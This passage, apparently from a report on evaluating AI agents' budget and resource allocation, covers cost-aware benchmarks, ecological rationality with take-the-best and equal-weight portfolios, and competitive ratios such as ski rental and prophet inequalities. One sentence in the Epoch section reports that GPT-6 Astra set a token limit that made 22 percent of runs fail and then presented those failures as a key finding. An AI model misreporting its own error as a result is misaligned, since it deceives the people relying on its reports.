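Another approach is to test spending decisions on a task that requires little other skill. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether models can identify when a reusable tool is worth building. In the abstract version, 60 balls in eight colours arrive one at a time. Three of the colours are common, but the model isn't told which. It may "keep" up to three colours, and keeping a colour earns a point for that ball and every later ball of the same colour. In the practical version, mathematical problems of eight types replace the balls, and the model keeps a type by writing a script that solves it.

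With balls, Claude Opus 4.8 almost always waited for a colour to recur, and 4 percent of its choices were colours it was seeing for the first time. With scripts, the figure was 99 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 24 percent with balls and 100 percent with scripts, although the researchers had to run it with reasoning off.

Choosing a colour at first sight isn't necessarily an error. In simulations where any mix of colours was equally likely, waiting for a second appearance earned 37.0 points and choosing at once earned 36.7. On the benchmark's own sequences, which always include a rare colour among the first three balls, the scores were 43.0 and 34.6. Stronger evidence of error is that the models' choices are inconsistent. In an intermediate version, the model had to submit code to claim a type, but the researchers didn't tell it that the score ignored whether the code worked. Opus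 still chose at first sight 92 percent of the time. Its scripting skill couldn't have affected the score, so the difference came from how it chose.

The same benchmark shows roughly how much an oracle gains from its extra information. An oracle that knew the whole sequence in advance would earn about 50 points, so even the sensible waiting rule gets only about 85 percent of the hindsight score. GPT-5.6 Sol got 78.3 percent with balls, much closer to the waiting rule's score than to the oracle's.

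Agents may allocate a budget badly because they don't accurately predict how much of it a task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' runs, then showed each model its own run turn by turn and asked how much more of the budget it would need. The models' estimates were usually too low. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping as soon as the model rated a task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

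Training can also help agents allocate their budget. *PORA* (2026) describes an agent that learned when to spend more on reasoning. On a coding test, it solved 93 of 126 problems. The same agent solved 92 when it always spent more, and used about twice as many tokens. On retail customer-service tasks, the learned policy made almost no difference.

### Agents that pay for every action

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, evaluate agents with USACOArena, a test that charges credits for tokens, hints and test runs. An agent gets 20 million credits and 12 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, worth 54 points in total. A hint costs at most 1,500 credits and a test run costs 10, so the leading agents spent nearly all their credits on tokens.

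Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.0 points to GPT-5-Codex's 9.39, but GPT-5-Codex had the best single run, with 29 points to Gemini's 19. Gemini attempted many problems and spent 13.8 million credits on average, while GPT-5-Codex attempted only those it was confident about and spent 4.7 million. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-Codex is the more capable of the two and scores lower on average because it is too cautious. That is plausible, since GPT-5-Codex left three quarters of its budget unspent, but one excellent run could also be luck.

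They also argue that the best agents are limited by capability and not by budget, which is hard to reconcile with blaming poor strategy for their results. Doubling Gemini's credits barely changed its score, from 13.2 to 13.0, while halving them reduced it to 8.3. GPT-5-Codex scored 12.0 with the normal budget and 4.3 with either half or double that. Extra credits should not lower an agent's score by two thirds, and each altered budget had only three runs, so this drop is probably noise.

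USACOArena has no same-model oracle, but the data in the paper's appendix are enough to make a rough one for Gemini. Gemini ran once on each problem alone, with about 10 million credits available each time. On the hardest of the four contests, it solved seven problems worth 17 points using 15.2 million credits in total, which fits within the contest budget. In the contest, it averaged 14.6 points. So it lost roughly 2.4 points to poor allocation or bad luck, and the other 37 points it missed were for problems it had also failed to solve when it ran on them alone. On this estimate, lack of skill accounts for most of the shortfall. The paper has no such record for GPT-5-Codex, the agent whose strategy it criticises most.

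### Reporting cost beside performance

Most evaluators who consider cost report what each agent spent alongside how well it did, rather than giving every agent the same budget. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did this for nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They plot accuracy against cost and mark the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent, or random mixture of agents, can match for less money. The most expensive model they ran was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks.

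An owner can use such a chart without deciding in advance what a correct answer is worth. In one test of web browsing, an agent built on GPT-5 cost $171 and one built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The agents also differed in model, scaffold and price per token, so the ninefold difference in cost doesn't show that either used its tokens badly. A price cut can move an agent onto the frontier without any change in its behaviour, and the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80 percent after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one benchmark when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, and in three when they counted tokens instead.

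The comparison of reasoning settings is better evidence about allocation, because it keeps the model, scaffold and benchmark the same. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The extra reasoning was apparently wasted in those cases, though noise could easily have hidden small benefits. A person also chose each setting for the whole benchmark, so the result doesn't measure how well the agent decides which tasks need more thought.

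Many leaderboards provide less information than this. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a computer terminal, listed 101 agents but did not track the cost of each run in comparable detail.

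## Ecological rationality: success in a particular environment

Resource rationality treats a shortcut as a way to save time or tokens by giving up some accuracy. Psychologists who study ecological rationality make the stronger claim that a simple rule suited to its environment can give better answers than a method that uses all the available information, even when gathering and processing that information takes no time or effort.

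Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, traces this idea to Herbert Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the mind and the environment. Studying one blade alone does not explain how the scissors cut. Gigerenzer, who introduced the term "ecological rationality", holds that a decision is rational if it works in the world, whether or not it agrees with the agent's other decisions. He recommends this standard for large worlds and for intractable problems, where nobody can maximise expected utility.

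To apply it, an evaluator has to specify an environment E, a goal, and a set of rival rules R. Let V(r, E) be how well rule r reaches the goal, on average, on new cases from E. Then r is ecologically rational in E, compared with R, if

V(r, E) ≥ V(r′, E) for every rule r′ in R

The cases must be new because a rule can do well on old ones by memorising them. An agent that had stored the best supplier for each of last year's orders would score 100 percent on those orders but might do no better than chance on next year's.

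The standard is comparative, so a rule can meet it and still make many mistakes. In *Ecological rationality and its contents*, Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000) accept that simple rules are often wrong, sometimes systematically. They ask only whether the rules are wrong more often than methods that need more information and computation.

### Take-the-best on two cities

Take-the-best, one of the strategies that people used in Krueger and colleagues' gambling experiment, is also the programme's most studied rule. In its original form it chooses between two options using yes-or-no facts, or cues. Suppose an agent has to say which German city has more inhabitants, Cologne or Kiel. It first needs to know how reliable each cue is. The validity of a cue is

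v = correct / (correct + wrong)

where the count includes only pairs of cities that differ on the cue. If 100 pairs contain exactly one city with a major trade fair, and that city is the larger one in 91 of them, the cue has a validity of 0.91.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein introduced the rule in 1996 with nine cues for the 83 German cities that had more than 100,000 inhabitants. Four of the cues are enough to show how it works:

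| | Validity | Cologne | Kiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Major trade fair | 0.91 | yes | no |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |

The agent starts with the most valid cue, which is whether a city is the national capital. Neither city is, so it moves on to the next cue. Cologne has a major trade fair and Kiel doesn't, so the agent stops and answers "Cologne". It never finds out that Kiel is a state capital, which would have counted in Kiel's favour. The answer is right, since Cologne has about a million inhabitants and Kiel about a quarter of a million. If no cue had separated the two cities, the agent would have guessed.

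The usual alternative is a linear model, which gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights of the cues each city has, and picks the city with the higher total. Multiple regression, a standard way to choose the weights, finds the ones that best fit past data.

Suppose the true weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, so later cues can never outweigh an earlier one. Statisticians call such weights noncompensatory. In that environment, take-the-best always gives the same answer as a linear model with the same order of cues, so it loses no accuracy by stopping early.

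With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the later cues can together outweigh the first. If city A has only the first cue and city B has the second and third, take-the-best picks A, but B has the higher total, 5 to 4. The two methods still often agree. If A has the first and third cues and B has the second and fourth, both methods pick A, whose total is higher by 6 to 4. A would have at least as high a total under any weights that decline down the list, because at every point in the list A has had at least as many cues as B, a condition called cumulative dominance.

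In 2013, Özgür Şimşek checked how common these conditions are in 51 data sets from fields such as biology, business and medicine. In half of the data sets, a rule like take-the-best must agree with a linear model on at least 90 percent of the comparisons. When Şimşek reduced all the cues to yes or no, the figure rose to 97 percent. This is good evidence that take-the-best is seldom much less accurate than a linear model with the same order of cues, though it doesn't show that either method is accurate.

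### How ignoring information can improve a prediction

Agreement with a linear model explains how take-the-best can tie with one. To see how it can win, it helps to divide a prediction's error into parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the data that no method can predict.

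Suppose the shop sells an average of 100 ice creams a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the owner wants to estimate that average. One method is to always estimate 90, whatever the data. Its bias is −10 and its variance is 0, so its average squared error is 100. Another method is to take the mean of the daily sales observed so far. It has no bias, but its variance is 400 divided by the number of days observed. A third method is to take the midpoint between 90 and that mean.

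| Days of data | Error of "always 90" | Error of the mean | Error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 75 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 35 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 30 |

With two days of data, the owner does better to ignore it than to trust it completely, but with 20 days, trusting it is best.

Take-the-best resembles the first method, except that it estimates one thing, the order of the cues. Regression estimates a weight for every cue while allowing for all the others, and when there are few cases, those weights can change a lot from sample to sample.

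A less-is-more effect occurs when one rule uses only part of the information that another uses and still predicts more accurately. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim reported an example in 2008. Some managers judge whether a customer is still active only by whether the customer has bought anything recently, for example in the past nine months. The researchers compared this rule with a statistical model that also used how often each customer had bought. The simple rule classified 83 percent of a clothing retailer's customers correctly, against 75 percent for the model. For an airline the figures were 77 and 74 percent, and for an online music shop the two methods were equally accurate.

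### Tournaments against regression

For the 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best, multiple regression and tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and weights them equally. They used 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to a random half of the cases and tested its predictions on the other half.

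| | Cues looked up | Correct on cases used for learning | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression came first on the old cases and last on the new ones, as expected of a high-variance method, but the margins were only a few points. The researchers had also reduced numerical cues to yes or no, which throws away information that regression can use. When they kept the full numbers, regression and take-the-best performed about equally well.

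In *Homo heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton added stronger competing methods to the comparison, including decision trees and a method that copies the answer from the most similar past case. Take-the-best still did well, especially with small samples. They then changed it to re-rank the remaining cues after each step by how well each one worked on the pairs that earlier cues had left undecided. This version used the relationships between cues, which ordinary take-the-best ignores, and it predicted less accurately. Because the two versions are otherwise the same, this result supports the bias-variance explanation better than another win over regression would have.

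Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love raised the main objection in 2018, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They built models with an adjustable setting, so that a model behaves like ordinary regression at one extreme and like take-the-best or tallying at the other. On the same 20 data sets, the best setting was usually in between, so it was better to give uncertain information less weight than to ignore it. In the ice-cream table, the midpoint also beats both extremes at 2, 4 and 10 days.

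A defender of simple rules can answer that finding the right setting also takes data. With two days of sales, the owner can't tell whether the midpoint is a good compromise. But the objection still means that the tournaments show only that take-the-best can beat a method that trusts small samples too much. They don't show that discarding information is the best response to a small sample.

### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

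Investment is a harder test for a simple rule, because professionals have strong incentives to find something better. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets for the best trade-off between return and risk, given each asset's expected return, its variance and its correlation with every other asset. With 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. The simple alternative, known as 1/N, is to put an equal share of the money in each asset, which requires no estimates.

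Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 1/N with 14 optimising methods on seven data sets in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). None of the 14 had a consistently higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

The results for one data set, sectors of the American stock market, show why. Markowitz's method would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if the investor had known the statistics of the whole period in advance. An investor who estimated them from past returns got 0.08, and equal division got 0.19. In simulations based on the American market, the basic version of Markowitz's method needed about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. The researchers used 60 or 120 months in their main tests,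 which is typical.

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the forecasts were at fault. Average returns over five or ten years can imply that stocks will lose money, which few investors would believe. When they used longer histories or simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the original comparison favoured 1/N by focusing on portfolios that relied on unreliable estimates and required a lot of trading. Their own optimising methods, which trade less, beat 1/N even with high transaction costs.

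DeMiguel and his co-authors compared 1/N with some serious alternatives, since several of their 14 methods were designed to reduce estimation error. But most of the assets in their data were funds of many stocks, so there was little risk left for equal division to reduce. Someone choosing among individual stocks is in a different environment. The study is still a good reason to include 1/N in any test of an investment agent, because a more elaborate method may fail to beat it.

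### Testing an agent where it will work

The same approach works for an AI agent. The evaluator describes the environment in which the agent will work, samples tasks from it, and compares the agent with other methods, including simple rules. The evaluator then varies the environment to find out where the agent stops outperforming them.

For the shop's agent, the environment might be all the orders the shop expects to place next year. Past orders are the obvious source of test cases, but the evaluator should draw them at random. If the owner picks memorable orders instead, the test will contain too many that went very badly.

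The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the mid-twentieth century that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In a 1991 study, Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting compared people's confidence with their accuracy on two sets of questions. On general-knowledge questions of the kind psychologists usually selected, people were 67 percent confident on average and got 53 percent right. On questions about randomly drawn pairs of German cities, they were 71 percent confident and got 72 percent right, so their overconfidence disappeared. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the city questions were also easier, and they found overconfidence on hard questions about randomly drawn pairs of American states. Both results are reasons not to treat an agent's score on selected questions as an estimate of how it will do at work.

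The evaluator could compare the shop's agent with simple rules such as "order from whoever delivered last time" and "order from the cheapest supplier with no failure in the last ten orders". If the agent, a language model with a search tool, can't beat the second rule, the owner doesn't need to pay for it. The evaluator can then change one feature of the environment at a time, such as the number of suppliers or the length of their records. The agent may do worse than the simple rule when every supplier has a long record but better when half of them are new, because only the agent can read the new suppliers' reviews.

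The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models in its own office, an environment it knows well. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each had one attempt, without help, at 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and data-centre research. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get.

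*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models scored when graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent each. They did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

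Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Earlier that month, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had reported a record score of 174 on that index for Claude Fable 5.2. A model can therefore set a record on a general index and still fall short of the staff in a particular office.

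The verdict also depends on whom the model is compared with. A model that performs worse than Epoch's employees might still do as well as an outside contractor, and a firm that would otherwise hire the contractor could reasonably use the model instead.

Eleven tasks are a small sample, and Epoch's researchers chose them instead of drawing them at random. They also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it makes sense for tracking progress on unsolved work, but it lowers the estimate of how much of the job an agent can do. Adding one task with a full score to 11 that average 65 percent would raise the average to about 68 percent.

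Epoch's video-game test is closer to varying the environment. *Slay the Spire* is a strategy game that came out nearly a decade ago, so models have read a lot about it. To see how much this helped them, researchers also had the models play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its games at the original's hardest difficulty and 35 percent at the sequel's. But the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier, and the best human players win about 85 percent of games in the original and 95 percent in the sequel. Astra's win rate was therefore a fifth of theirs in the original and a little over a third in the sequel, so its skill evidently didn't depend only on what it had read about the old game. Without the human win rates, it would be hard to tell how much of Astra's improvement came from the easier setting.

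An evaluator who has no records to sample from could have a language model write the tasks. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) did this to study people in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. They asked an early Claude model for pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then for 20 plausible values of each pair. About 75 percent of the resulting 10,000 relationships were linear, 12 percent exponential, 7 percent quadratic and 6 percent periodic. They compared statistics like these with those of 60 real data sets and found a similar pattern.

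They also produced three environments for choices between two options. In the first, the cues came in order of importance. In the second, every cue pointed in a known direction. In the third, the model received neither instruction. They trained a separate neural network on each environment and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally it weighted the cues. The coefficient is 0 for equal weights and, for example, 0.38 for weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1.

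| Training environment | Gini coefficient of the network's weights | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in order of importance | 0.34 | One good reason |
| Direction of each cue known | 0.07 | Equal weights |
| Neither | 0.18 | Different weight for each cue |

The networks learned these shortcuts from training for accuracy alone, which supports the claim that simple strategies can be good responses to an environment and not only ways to save effort.

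Generated tasks have a weakness that matters more for testing agents than for Jagadish and colleagues' research. A language model that generates tasks about suppliers relies on what people have written about how suppliers behave. If the tested agent learned from the same texts, its errors may match the errors in the tasks, and the test will then overrate it. Comparing the generated tasks with real data reduces this risk, but an evaluator with plenty of real data could sample tasks from it instead.

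### Where one environment ends and another begins

The main objection to the standard is that the result depends on how the evaluator defines the environment. Suppose the shop's simple rule earns $50 in an ordinary week and $10 in a holiday week, when the usual suppliers run out of stock. The agent earns $45 in an ordinary week and $40 in a holiday week. The evaluator could reasonably define the environment as ordinary weeks, holiday weeks or the whole year. The simple rule earns more in ordinary weeks, while the agent earns more in holiday weeks. Over a whole year, the agent earns more if more than one week in seven is a holiday week.

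Rankings of real models change in the same way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall Epoch index, 166 to 164, but behind it on the software benchmarks, 164 to 167. Even evaluators who set out to measure valuable work can disagree about what to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their test despite doing badly at software engineering, so a test with a larger share of software tasks might have had a different winner.

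An evaluator who may choose the environment after seeing the results can make almost any agent look good, in the extreme case by counting only the week in which it did best. This is the same fault as adding hidden costs until a person's behaviour looks resource-rational, and the remedy is similar. Fixing the environment before the test prevents this cheating, but the owner still won't know what will happen when the agent moves to a second shop.

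Todd and colleagues reply that a rule fits a structure of information, and the same structure can occur in many subjects. In their words, take-the-best is "not a German cities heuristic". It suits any choice in which each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, whether the options are cities or suppliers. They add that simple rules tend to keep working in a new environment because they have few parameters to fit to the old one. If the new environment is very different, the agent can switch to another rule. Choosing that rule need not take complex reasoning, since the agent could use whichever one has succeeded most often in similar situations.

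This is a good answer for take-the-best, because mathematicians have proved which structures suit it. Before moving the rule to a new shop, the owner can check whether the cues there have one of those structures. But the check requires some past cases with known outcomes, and an owner who has those can also test the rule on them directly. The suggestion about switching is less convincing, because finding a good set of rules to switch between can itself be intractable.

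The structure of an environment can also change without the agent visibly moving to a new one. The nine-month rule for customers may work well until the shop starts selling Christmas decorations. People who buy them every December will have bought nothing for nine months by September, so the rule will classify them as inactive three months before they return.

The reply is weakest for language-model agents. Take-the-best has three steps, and anyone who reads them can work out what they rely on. Nobody can yet do this for a policy encoded in billions of weights, so an evaluator has to find out by experiment which features of an environment the agent depends on. Changing the features one at a time tests only those that somebody thought to change. The owner of the second shop would be wise to run the agent alongside the simple rule for a few weeks before trusting it with the orders.

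## Competitive ratio: a guarantee against the worst case

Running a new agent alongside a simple rule for a few weeks protects the owner only if later weeks resemble the trial. The competitive ratio is a standard that doesn't depend on this. It compares a policy's result with the best possible result on every possible input, and counts only the worst comparison.

Computer scientists use it for online problems, in which the input arrives piece by piece and the agent has to act before seeing the rest. (The name has nothing to do with the internet.) The offline optimum is the best result open to someone who knew the whole input in advance. When the aim is to keep costs low, the competitive ratio of a policy A is

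CR(A) = the largest value, over all inputs σ, of cost(A, σ) / OPT(σ)

Here OPT(σ) is the cost of the offline optimum on the input σ. If the policy involves chance, its cost is the expected cost. A ratio of 1 would mean the policy never loses anything by not knowing the future. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, add that the offline optimum must obey the same constraints as the agent, so that its only advantage over the agent is knowing the future. When the agent earns money instead of spending it, the competitive ratio is the smallest value, over all inputs, of the agent's earnings divided by the optimal earnings, so higher is better and 1 is the maximum.

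The definition of the competitive ratio contains no probabilities, so an evaluator doesn't have to estimate how likely each input is, although someone still has to specify which inputs are possible.

### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who doesn't know how many days the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 per day, and buying them costs 10. Someone who knew the season would last x days would pay x or 10, whichever is less.

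Suppose the skier rents for nine days and buys on the tenth. If the season lasts nine days or fewer, the skier pays the same as the optimum. If it lasts longer, the skier pays 9 + 10 = 19 and the optimum is 10. The cost is therefore never more than 1.9 times the optimum. Other rules do worse:

| Day of purchase | Worst length of season | Cost | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 10 | 1 | 10 |
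| 5 | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 days or more | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 15 days or more | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |

No deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) has a ratio below 1.9. Each morning the skier learns only that the season is still going, so a deterministic rule only chooses the day t on which to buy. An adversary who knows t can end the season that evening. The skier has then paid t − 1 in rent and 10 for the skis, or t + 9 in total.

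- If t is 10 or less, the optimum is t. The ratio is (t + 9)/t = 1 + 9/t, which is at least 1.9.
- If t is more than 10, the optimum is 10. The ratio is (t + 9)/10, which is at least 2.
- If the skier never buys, a long season of x days costs x/10 times the optimum, and this has no upper limit.

For skis that cost b, the same argument gives a best ratio of 2 − 1/b, which people usually round to 2.

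The skier can do better by choosing at random which day to buy, provided the adversary must set the season's length without seeing the choice. Anna Karlin and colleagues worked out the best probabilities in 1994. With a price of 10, the probability of buying on day i is proportional to 0.9^(10−i), so it rises from 5.95 percent on the first day to 15.35 percent on the tenth. A one-day season then costs 0.0595 × 10 + 0.9405 × 1 = 1.54 on average, compared with an optimal cost of 1. A season of ten days or more costs 15.4 on average, compared with 10. The ratio is about 1.54 for every season length. As the price of the skis rises, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, and no randomised rule has a better guarantee.

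This guarantee applies only to the average cost. A skier who happens to buy on the first day of a one-day season still pays ten times the optimum. If the adversary can run a copy of an agent's software, including its random numbers, the ratio is again at least 1.9.

### Accepting offers that expire

Suppose an agent is selling something for the shop and has to accept or reject each offer before it sees the next. If it knows only how many offers will come, and they come in random order, it can reject roughly the first 37 percent and then take the first one that beats all earlier ones. This earns on average at least 1/e (about 0.368) of the highest offer. If the agent knows the probability distribution of each offer in advance, it can earn on average at least 1/2 of what a seller who foresaw every offer would earn, or at least 0.745 if all the offers come from the same distribution.

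Even an agent that makes no mistakes can earn much less than the prophet. Suppose the shop is selling an old painting. The first buyer offers $100. The second is a collector who has a 1 percent chance of offering $10,000 and otherwise offers nothing. Taking the $100 and waiting for the collector are both worth $100 on average, so no policy can earn more than that. The prophet would wait only when the $10,000 was coming, and would earn 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 100 = $199 on average. The agent's score is therefore 100/199, or about 0.50.

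As with the remote digit of π, the shortfall comes from what the agent couldn't know, not from its mistakes. The ratio still ranks agents correctly on a single problem, since every agent's earnings are divided by the same 199. But a score of 0.50 may be the best possible on one problem and poor on another.

Some recent work therefore compares agents with the best policy that doesn't know the future, called the philosopher. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is in one of several possible markets. The agent knows how likely each market is but not which one it is in, and it learns more from every offer. In an example with three offers, the best policy earns about 5, while a policy that ignores what earlier offers reveal about the market earns about 4.

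Finding the philosopher's policy exactly can mean working through exponentially many possible histories. AmaniHamedani and colleagues get close to it by repeatedly improving a simpler rule. At each step, the new policy either follows the old rule or accepts the first offer that is large compared with an upper estimate of what any policy could expect to earn. If the old rule guarantees a fraction α of the philosopher's expected earnings, the new one guarantees 1/(1 + ln(1/α)). Starting from 1/e, the guarantee rises to 0.50, then 0.59, then 0.66, and enough steps bring it as close to 1 as desired. The computation is fast when all the offers in a given market come from the same distribution, and only somewhat slower otherwise. But they prove that no policy can guarantee much more than 1/e of the prophet's expected earnings when there are many possible markets.

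In the painting example, an agent that takes the $100 scores 1 against the philosopher, which is a fairer score. But the philosopher is the ideal of expected utility theory, limited to information the agent could have had. To use this standard, an evaluator must first list the possible markets and give each a probability, and the competitive ratio was attractive because it didn't require those probabilities.

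### How the worst case can mislead

A ratio that depends only on the worst input can also be the same for policies that perform very differently. The best-known example is paging. A computer keeps k pages of data in a fast memory called a cache. When a program requests a page that isn't there, the computer has to load it, which is slow, and remove another page to make room. One policy removes the page that has gone unused for longest, and another removes the page that has been in the cache for longest. Zhao and colleagues note that both have a competitive ratio of k, and that no deterministic policy has a lower one.

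With k + 1 pages in total, the adversary always requests the one missing from memory. The computer then has to load a page on every request. Someone who knew the future would remove the page that won't be needed for the longest time, and would load only about one page per k requests.

Ordinary programs instead tend to return to pages they have just used. Suppose the cache holds two pages and a program requests A, B, A, C, A, D, A, E, A, F. The first policy loads six pages, the minimum for six different pages. The second policy loads eight, because it repeatedly removes A when A has been in the cache longest. An evaluator who looked only at the competitive ratio would call the two policies equally good.

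The ratio also rises as the cache grows. Going from 2 pages to 1,000 never makes the first policy load more pages, but its ratio goes from 2 to 1,000, because the offline optimum gets the larger cache too. (With randomisation, the best ratio for 1,000 pages is about 7.5.)

Another objection is that the worst inputs are too contrived to matter. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (Banerjee, Jiang and Munagala, 2026) examines this by deleting parts of the input at random. Suppose each buyer of the painting has a 50 percent chance of turning up. An agent that takes the $100 if it can, and otherwise waits for the collector, now earns $75 on average. The prophet earns $99.75, so the agent's ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The paper proves that no set of offers can be as bad as possible both before and after such deletions.

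The guaranteed improvement is small, however. When each offer has a 50 percent chance of disappearing, the ratio is provably at least about 0.51 in one of the two cases. An adversary who knew how many buyers would stay away could also construct a new set of offers that brings the ratio back to 1/2. In paging, some bad inputs remain bad after the deletions. If a program requests pages at random from a set of k + 1, removing some of the requests leaves a random sequence that is just as hard. The objection is therefore stronger for some problems than for others.

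### Using a forecast without trusting it

The rule for buying skis doesn't depend on what the skier knows about the weather. If the last 20 seasons all lasted more than a month, a skier following the rule would still rent for nine days before buying, and would probably pay 19 in total instead of the 10 it costs to buy at once.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, first version 2018) shows how to use a forecast without depending on it. The naive method is to buy at once if the forecast is at least 10 days, and otherwise to keep renting. This is optimal when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 9 days and the season lasts 100, the skier pays 100 instead of 10, and a longer season would make the ratio worse.

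Their rule has a setting λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is for at least b days, where b is the price of the skis, the skier buys on day λb. If it is for fewer, the skier buys on day b/λ. (Both are rounded up.) With λ = 0.5 and a price of 10, that means buying on day 5 or on day 20:

| Forecast | Actual season | Cost | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | 10 days or more | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
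| 10 days or more | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Fewer than 10 days | 7 days | 7 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Fewer than 10 days | 20 days or more | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

A rule's consistency is its worst ratio when the forecast is right, and its robustness is its worst ratio whether or not the forecast is right. Kumar and colleagues prove that the consistency is at most 1 + λ and the robustness at most 1 + 1/λ. Here those bounds are 1.5 and 3. If a forecast of a long season is right, the skier pays at most b + λb, which is 1 + λ times the optimum of b. If that forecast is wrong, the worst case is a season that ends on the day of purchase. The skier has then paid b + λb against an optimum of λb, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. If a forecast of a short season is wrong, the skier pays at most b + b/λ against an optimum of b, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/λ.

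A skier who trusts the forecast more can choose a smaller λ. At λ = 0.1 the guarantees are 1.1 and 11. At λ = 1 the forecast no longer matters, and the skier buys on day 10, as under the old rule. According to Zhao and colleagues, apart from rounding, no deterministic rule can improve one guarantee without worsening the other.

The skier has to choose λ before finding out how good the forecast is. One way to compare choices is to average the worst ratio when the forecast is right and the worst ratio when it is wrong, weighted by how often each happens. With λ = 0.5 these ratios are 1.4 and 2.9, so the average is below the old rule's 1.9 if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time. When the forecast is only slightly wrong, the ratio is usually lower than 2.9. For example, if the forecast is for 12 days and the season lasts 9, the skier pays 14 instead of 9, a ratio of about 1.6.

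How much an agent must give up for this protection depends on the problem. In *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026) study offers that expire, using a prediction of the highest offer that is never too high. The agent accepts the first offer that reaches both the prediction and a minimum calculated from the known distributions. This guarantees 3/4 of the prophet's earnings if the prediction is exact, and 1/2 even if it is useless. But if the prediction can also be far too high, the two guarantees can't add up to more than 1, so an agent that wants 3/4 when the prediction is right can't guarantee more than 1/4 when it is wrong. Trusting the prediction completely is worse, because according to *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025), the rule that guarantees 0.745 when its predicted distribution is right guarantees nothing when it is wrong.

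### Bounding a language model's worst case

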